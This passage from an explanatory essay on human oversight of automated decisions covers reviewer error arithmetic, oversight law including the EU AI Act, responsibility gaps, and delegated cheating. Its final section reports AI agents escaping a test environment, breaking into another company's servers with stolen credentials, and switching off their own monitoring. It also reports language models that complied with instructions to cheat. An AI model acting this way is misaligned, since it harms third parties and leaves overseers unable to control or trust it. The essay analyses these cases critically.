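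The testers worked in a test environment where a disaster would have done them no harm, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Still, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command.

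### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer can overturn correct decisions as well as miss wrong ones. Suppose the hospital's software places 1,000 orders and gets 20 wrong. Leila catches 6 of the errors (30%) and misses 14. She also wrongly changes 3% of the 980 correct orders, which is about 29. With her review, patients get about 43 wrong orders instead of 20.

Urging Leila to be more vigilant would not solve this. Even if she caught every one of the software's errors, the 29 that she introduced would still outnumber the original 20. To see when her review reduces errors, let e be the share of orders the software gets wrong, c the share of those errors she catches, and f the share of good orders she spoils. Her review helps if

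c × e > f × (1 − e)

With c at 30% and f at 3%, her review helps only if the software gets more than about 9% of orders wrong. It would have helped with an older version that made 150 errors in 1,000 orders, because she would have caught 45 and added about 26. As software improves, a check that used to protect patients can start to harm them, even though the reviewer is as good as ever. Moor's example of passengers who cause crashes by overriding their cars shows the same problem.

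The hospital could make Leila's review worthwhile by changing how she does it. Suppose the software can mark the 100 orders where its output is least certain, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. If she reviewed only those, she would have ten times as long for each and might catch 60% of their errors. Alternatively, she could still review every order but have a colleague confirm each change. If the colleague confirmed eight in ten of her good changes and one in ten of her bad ones, most of the harm would disappear, but the colleague would make about 35 extra checks.

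| How the hospital reviews 1,000 orders | Errors caught | Good orders spoiled | Wrong orders at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews them | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Leila reviews all of them | 6 | 29 | 43 |
| Leila reviews all of them and misses no errors | 20 | 29 | 29 |
| A colleague confirms Leila's changes | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| Leila reviews only the 100 doubtful orders | 9 | 3 | 14 |

Counting errors also treats them as equally bad. If a missed error means a severe allergic reaction and a spoiled order means a slightly less suitable antibiotic, Leila's original review may be worth having. She prevents 6 errors and adds 29, so her review does more good than harm if each error she prevents is at least five times as bad as each one she adds.

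A hospital needs Leila's figures to make any of these calculations. It could find out how many errors she catches by planting a few wrong orders and making sure that none can reach a patient, much as Anthropic's study planted dangerous commands. To estimate how many good orders she spoils, it could ask a panel of doctors to compare the orders before and after her changes, without telling them which version was hers.

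### What experiments found about people working with AI

The arithmetic assumes that a person can make a good system worse, and experiments suggest that this is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks. MIT Sloan notes that combinations did better when the task was to create something, such as a piece of writing.

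Adding the AI helped when people already outperformed it, probably because they could tell which of its suggestions to ignore. But when the AI outperformed the people, adding them made the results worse. Leila's case fits the second pattern, since the software has a lower error rate than she does.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, when AI systems were much weaker. People now outperform AI at fewer tasks, so human reviewers probably reduce accuracy in more cases. But the experiments measured average performance, and a hospital might accept slightly worse orders on average if a reviewer prevented the rare fatal one.

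Later studies suggest that people help most when they have knowledge the AI lacks. The Alibaba workers who rescued chats about technical problems had such knowledge, while the players who overrode the model's advice in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining games mostly did not.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar result from an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems, based on over 2,100 written cases. Groups with both people and AI were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the two made different mistakes that tended to cancel out.

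The members of such groups each reach a diagnosis and someone combines the answers, whereas Leila sees the software's order before she forms an opinion. If she chose a drug first and then compared it with the software's choice, the hospital could look more closely at the cases where they disagreed. She would need much more time for each order, so this would work best for a small number of serious cases.

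### Rules that require a human check

Governments often require human oversight of algorithms without asking whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Agencies can therefore adopt faulty algorithms with a false sense of security, then blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistakes.

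Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, has also applied the criticism to companies. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule", in a discussion of how people review Gmail account bans. A reviewer who had to check 200 bans in a morning would have little choice but to approve most of them.

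Green proposes that institutions oversee government algorithms in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

In Leila's hospital, the first stage would have exposed the problem, because someone would have had to test Leila before relying on her. But the proposal would delay useful systems, and it relies on reviewers being willing to refuse approval. Robodebt's officials went ahead with averaging despite legal advice against it, so written evidence protects people only if somebody outside the agency can act on it.

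The European Union's AI Act contains a more detailed duty than most of the policies Green criticises. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

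- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

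Article 14 requires that overseers have real power to reverse the output, which is more than being able to click "confirm". The weakest item on its list is awareness of automation bias, since Leila could take a course on it and still find it hard to concentrate on the nine-hundredth order. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could give people every ability it lists and leave them no better at finding mistakes. Regulators and courts may, however, come to read the word "effectively" more strictly.

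Nobody will find out soon whether the EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight work. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies time to prepare, and regulators could use it to test what kinds of oversight work. Meanwhile, job applicants have to rely on other laws, such as Article 22 of the GDPR.

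### Two conditions for meaningful control

Green's criticism raises the question of what oversight would have to achieve. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have argued since the 2010s that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but engineers and governments were unsure what the phrase required them to build or prohibit. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes that a system must meet two conditions.

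The first, which they call tracking, is that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. They give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but researchers discovered that it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

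Drug software could fail in the same way. Suppose doctors ordered high doses in ward 6 because the patients there were young and strong enough to tolerate them, and the software learned to order high doses for anyone in that ward. Its record would be excellent until the hospital moved elderly patients there.

The second condition, tracing, requires someone involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but think the weapon is more capable than it is. Everyone means well, but nobody meets both requirements.

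On this account, a person can control a system without approving each of its actions. A commander who knows a weapon well, and uses it only where it can work as intended, may have more control than an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Changing the surroundings can also increase control. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly is under better control on a road where cyclists have their own lane.

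Human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, because that suits his purpose, the weapon is under his control and he is guilty of what it does.

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons the system should follow. A hospital manager may want cheap drugs, a doctor the most effective ones, and a patient the ones that won't make her sick. Software could track any of these reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it. The tracing condition is hard to meet with language models, because even their developers can't fully predict them. But it requires understanding what a system can do, which is easier than understanding how it works inside. A pharmacist who has tested the software for a year might understand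 it well enough to meet the condition.

### Responsibility gaps

A system that fails the tracing condition may do harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. People usually hold a machine's maker or user responsible because one of them could have predicted and controlled what it did. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its maker and user may both be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias argued that it would be unfair to blame them for something outside their control, and that societies must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

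In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. If one commits what would be a war crime, the programmers may have warned everyone about its limits, and they couldn't control what it learned later. The commander gave an order but didn't choose the victims. The machine chose them, but it can't suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

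One reply is that whoever hands over a decision remains answerable for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this with tossing a coin to settle an important matter. The person who tosses it can't blame the coin for an outcome they couldn't predict, because they chose to rely on it. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when they crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, managers who let software order drugs after a week of testing are responsible for the foreseeable results, even if they had never heard of the patient affected.

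Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, makes the reply more precise by separating original decisions from derivative ones. A sport's governing body makes an original decision when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative ones by applying them. Suppose an emergency department nurse follows the hospital's guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible. Alrawashdeh concludes that computers may make derivative decisions if a person is willing to take responsibility for them, but should never make original ones, because a computer can't be a moral agent.

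Alrawashdeh counts judges' decisions as derivative, so this argument would allow computers to do work that Weizenbaum and Susienka want to keep for people. It is also harder to tell whether a decision is derivative when current AI makes it than when a referee does. An instruction such as "keep the ward's patients safe and comfortable" leaves so much open that the software would partly be writing the rules itself.

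The coin comparison works for risks that the person knew about or should have known about. If a drug combination turns out to be dangerous in a way no scientist suspected, it would be unfair to blame the managers for the death, just as it would be unfair to blame a doctor who had prescribed it. Some harms are nobody's fault, so the lack of anyone to blame is not by itself an objection to using a machine.

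Someone can also have to pay for harm without being to blame for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention, while some civil liability requires only that a person's activity caused the harm. A hospital could therefore owe the dead patient's family compensation and an explanation even if nobody deserves punishment. The law can close much of the gap this way, though that won't satisfy relatives who want somebody to admit a wrong.

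The wrong person may get the blame. Leila's name is on all 1,000 approvals, so anyone investigating one of the 14 errors she missed will find her first. If the hospital gave her three minutes an order and never tested how many mistakes she caught, it could have predicted that she would miss some. The managers who set her workload, and the supplier who knew the software's error rate, had much more power to prevent the harm than she did.

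### Cheating through a machine

People may remain answerable for what they delegate without feeling that they are. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a game in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on up to 6 cents. They could cheat by reporting a higher number than they had rolled.

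The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. The ways of instructing the machine differed in how explicit people had to be if they wanted to cheat. Some participants wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". Some chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine on. Others set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

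| Who reported the rolls, and on what instructions | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine, following rules the participant wrote | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine, with a goal the participant set on a dial | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of seeing oneself as a cheat. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing that they are cheating, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine.

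The game involved at most 60 cents, and some participants may have treated a dial marked "maximize profit" as an invitation from the experimenters. Changing the labels made little difference, but both versions presented profit as a legitimate goal. Real software often presents profit that way too. A hospital manager who would never write "give the cheaper drug to patients who won't complain" might readily tell a system to cut drug costs by 10%.

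Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language. In the die game, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people to. In a second game, participants reported their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Here they asked machines to be slightly more dishonest, declaring 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for human agents.

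When instructed to cheat fully, people complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although they lost money by refusing. The four language models complied about 60% of the time in the tax game and 95% in the die game. A clerk who refuses to falsify a report provides oversight without any policy requiring it, and a firm that replaces the clerk with software may lose that oversight without noticing.

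All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective remedy in the experiments was a message at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly forbade misreporting. General reminders about honesty worked less well, which is a problem because nobody can write a specific prohibition for every way to cheat. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that let people claim not to know how the machine will interpret them. In the experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do this kind of task themselves in future, which suggests that most wanted responsibility for it.

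### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit may soon test who is responsible when agents do something nobody told them to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

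The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. It calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with the public. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attorney general's office argued that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

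In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (The Wall Street Journal), Wells (2026) quotes Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." Bonta holds the people who create and operate the machines responsible. He also called the attack the predictable result of OpenAI's culture and said it was one of 80 known incidents.

The claim about predictability matters most for the responsibility gap, because Matthias's argument applies to harms that makers could not have foreseen. If OpenAI had seen its models misbehave dozens of times and kept testing them without adequate controls, it resembles the drunk driver, even though no employee chose Hugging Face as a target.

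OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the incident. If the problem is common to all the labs, that is some evidence that it is hard to solve, but also evidence that OpenAI knew about it, and a company can usually postpone a test it can't yet make safe.

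The suit also concerns oversight. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Leila may miss a bad order because she is tired, but the software doesn't hide it from her. If an agent can turn off its monitoring, the overseer needs a separate record that the agent can't access, and someone other than the agent to read it.

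Bonta still has to prove his allegations, and a settlement could leave the legal questions open. The facts are also simpler than they might have been, because OpenAI built, tested and ran the agents. If a customer had been running them on its own task, a court would have to decide how much of the harm the customer could have prevented and how much only the developer could have.
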